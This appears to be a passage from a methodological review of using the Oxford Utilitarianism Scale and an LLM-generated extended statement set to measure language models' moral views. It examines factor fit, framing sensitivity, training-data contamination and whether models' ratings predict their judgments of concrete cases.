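The German translation in the 15-language study had not matched the structure of the English version. Ambrasė and colleagues tested a different German translation. A single-factor model fitted their data very poorly, with a CFI of 0.38, while the two-factor model reached 0.92. Alpha was 0.76 for beneficence and 0.72 for harm, which is good for short subscales.

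The fit became clearly acceptable (CFI = 0.96) only after the team let two pairs of items correlate beyond what the shared factor explained. One pair was the kidney and leg items, which both involve giving up a body part. The other was the item about caring equally for everyone and the item about donating spare money. Because the team chose these changes after seeing the data, they should be confirmed in a new sample.

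These extra correlations could be a bigger problem when statements are generated in bulk. Among the five beneficence items, two of the ten pairs needed an extra correlation. The 50 new beneficence statements form 1,225 pairs, and if the language model repeatedly writes about money, food and medical sacrifice, hundreds of those pairs could easily overlap in similar ways. People's answers might then cluster by topic instead of forming a single factor for beneficence.

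The German averages also show how much the comparison with lay people depends on the sample chosen. The German sample, with an average age of 25, scored 4.33 on beneficence, while the sample that the benchmark used scored 3.65. Mixtral scored 4.21, which is significantly above the benchmark's sample and slightly below the German one.

The OUS is therefore good enough for studying which people within a population lean more towards utilitarianism. It is much less reliable for comparing the averages of different populations, and the benchmark's main finding is such a comparison.

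### What a rating shows about a language model

According to Lin, the evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim. A researcher who uses a model to write statements only has to show that the statements are good. Describing a model's moral position requires stable answers, statements that belong together, sensible relations with other measures and some evidence of how the model reaches its ratings. To compare a model's average rating on a fixed scale with people's, the researcher must also show that people and models with the same underlying attitude are equally likely to choose each of the seven answers.

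Marraffini and colleagues don't test this last condition, and there is good reason to doubt that it holds. Suppose safety training lowers a model's rating by a point whenever a statement mentions harming an innocent person, regardless of how the model would judge an actual case. Then most of the gap on the harm subscale, where GPT-4's average is about 1.3 points below the public's, would reflect a reaction to certain words.

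Lin reviews several examples of unstable answers from models. In one study, models' moral judgments changed dramatically when the label "Case 1" became "(A)". In another, models agreed both that they were introverts and that they were extraverts. Factor analysis of models' answers to personality questionnaires has also grouped items by scoring direction rather than by trait. A set of statements all scored in the same direction can't reveal this last problem, because it has no oppositely scored statements to compare.

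Current models can still be sensitive to framing. In 2026, Kundu and colleagues told models how much they had in common with the other player in a game. Some models cooperated significantly less when the same kind of information described differences instead of similarities.

Models' performance also depends on the type of task. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reused MoReBench, the collection of dilemmas with experts' criteria for good moral reasoning. When models wrote free answers to 100 of the dilemmas, three leading models scored 68 to 72 percent on the experts' criteria, and four small models scored 53 to 58 percent. When the same models wrote lists of criteria instead, the leading models' lists captured 84 to 89 percent of the experts' points, and the small models' captured 81 to 86 percent.

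A list has more room for separate points than an essay, so the second task may be easier. The result still matters for comparing models, because a gap of more than ten points almost disappeared when the task changed. Marraffini and colleagues found that larger models scored closer to lay people, and that pattern might also depend on the form of the question.

A model's rating may not match the reasons it gives. Erisken and colleagues print a discussion in which six models discuss whether there is a duty to share food equally with a stranger when survival is at stake. All six end up rating the statement 5 (slight agreement), although several have argued that their own survival comes first. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that "preserving one's own life is paramount" and still gave a 5. This is a single example from a group discussion, and written reasoning isn't a reliable record of how a model reached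 its answer. But a reader who saw only the ratings would conclude that all six models accepted a duty to share equally.

### Statements a model may have seen before

The nine OUS statements have been public since 2017, and many papers print them in full, often alongside average scores. A model may therefore have learned how people usually answer them or what psychologists say about them, and its rating could partly repeat what it learned.

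Lin advises researchers to reword well-known questionnaire items without changing their meaning, rather than give them to models word for word, and to compare the answers. A consistent difference suggests that the model is recalling text it has seen.

An advantage of the extended set is that its statements were new when the nine models answered them. The models' averages barely changed from those on the original OUS statements, which would be surprising if the models had mainly been repeating published answers. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain the benchmark's results, at least for the models that answered both sets. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini answered only the original statements, so memorisation could still explain their results.

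The comparison can't rule out subtler kinds of recall, because the new statements still resemble the old ones and familiar thought experiments. A model trained on many discussions of torturing a suspect to stop a bomb may answer the painkiller statement the same way, without taking the differences into account. A difference between the two sets would also have been hard to interpret, because poorly written new statements could have caused it as easily as recall of the old ones. Close rewordings of each OUS statement would be a better test, because only the wording would change.

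New statements can also end up in models' training data once they are published. Marraffini and colleagues released their data publicly in 2024, and Kundu and colleagues used the statements with models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, whose training data could have included them. Anyone who extends a scale for testing models should keep some statements private and write new ones every year or so. A cheap generator is very useful for this.

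### Stated positions and concrete cases

People's general moral views usually fit their judgments of particular cases fairly well. In the German study, people with higher beneficence scores were more likely to approve of costly or impartial help in specific dilemmas (*r* = 0.54). This result and the correlation of −0.64 for harm are good evidence that the OUS measures something that also affects how people judge cases.

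Models don't necessarily show the same consistency. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 two questionnaires about the same moral values. One asked how relevant general considerations, such as fairness, were to right and wrong. The other described specific violations, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers, and asked how wrong they were. Each model was reasonably consistent within each questionnaire, but its judgments of the specific violations contradicted the general values it had endorsed.

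That is a serious problem for anyone who relies on agreement between two sets of statements. The OUS and the extended set use the same kind of sentence and the same kind of response, so a model could answer both consistently and still judge actual cases quite differently from what its answers suggest. But both models in that study are now old, and newer ones may do better.

The extended set could help test this because many of its statements describe more specific situations than the OUS does. A researcher could turn each statement into a short case with named people and ask what one of them should do. For example, the painkiller statement could become a request from a laboratory director deciding whether to approve the experiment. If a model rejects the general statement but helps the director plan the experiment, its rating is a poor predictor of its behavior.

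### Evidence that would settle the question

A survey of about 500 people that included the new statements, the OUS and some dilemmas would largely answer this question for people. The new statements would need to form the two intended factors and predict judgments of the dilemmas about as well as the OUS does. It would be acceptable for the beneficence statements to cluster by topic if the clusters correlated well with one another.

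For models, testing many more of them would be the most useful change. With fifty models, an observed correlation of 0.85 between old and new scores would have a 95 percent interval of about 0.75 to 0.91, instead of 0.44 to 0.97 with nine. The models should come from as many developers as possible, since several versions of one model add little. The analysis should treat the statements as a sample, so that sixty answers to one statement don't count as sixty pieces of evidence.

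Each model should also answer reversed and reworded versions of the statements, followed by concrete cases based on them. Results like these would count strongly in the set's favour:

- Correlations between statements depend more on the subscale than on the scoring direction.
- A model's position changes by less than half a point when the statements are reversed or reworded.
- Scores predict judgments of concrete cases with a correlation of at least 0.5, as in people.

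If scoring direction mattered more than subscale, the averages would mainly measure how readily a model agrees with statements. If the first two results held but the third did not, the set would measure a stable way of answering questionnaires, which is worth knowing but isn't a moral position in any useful sense.

Comparing models directly with people would require a further test of whether each statement works the same way for both. Some of the 90 statements would probably fail, and the researcher could compare people and models on the rest.

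The nine original statements should go through the same tests as the new ones. If the new statements failed with language models, the problem might be the OUS as much as GPT-4's additions, because Kahane and colleagues designed the scale only for people and tested it only on them.
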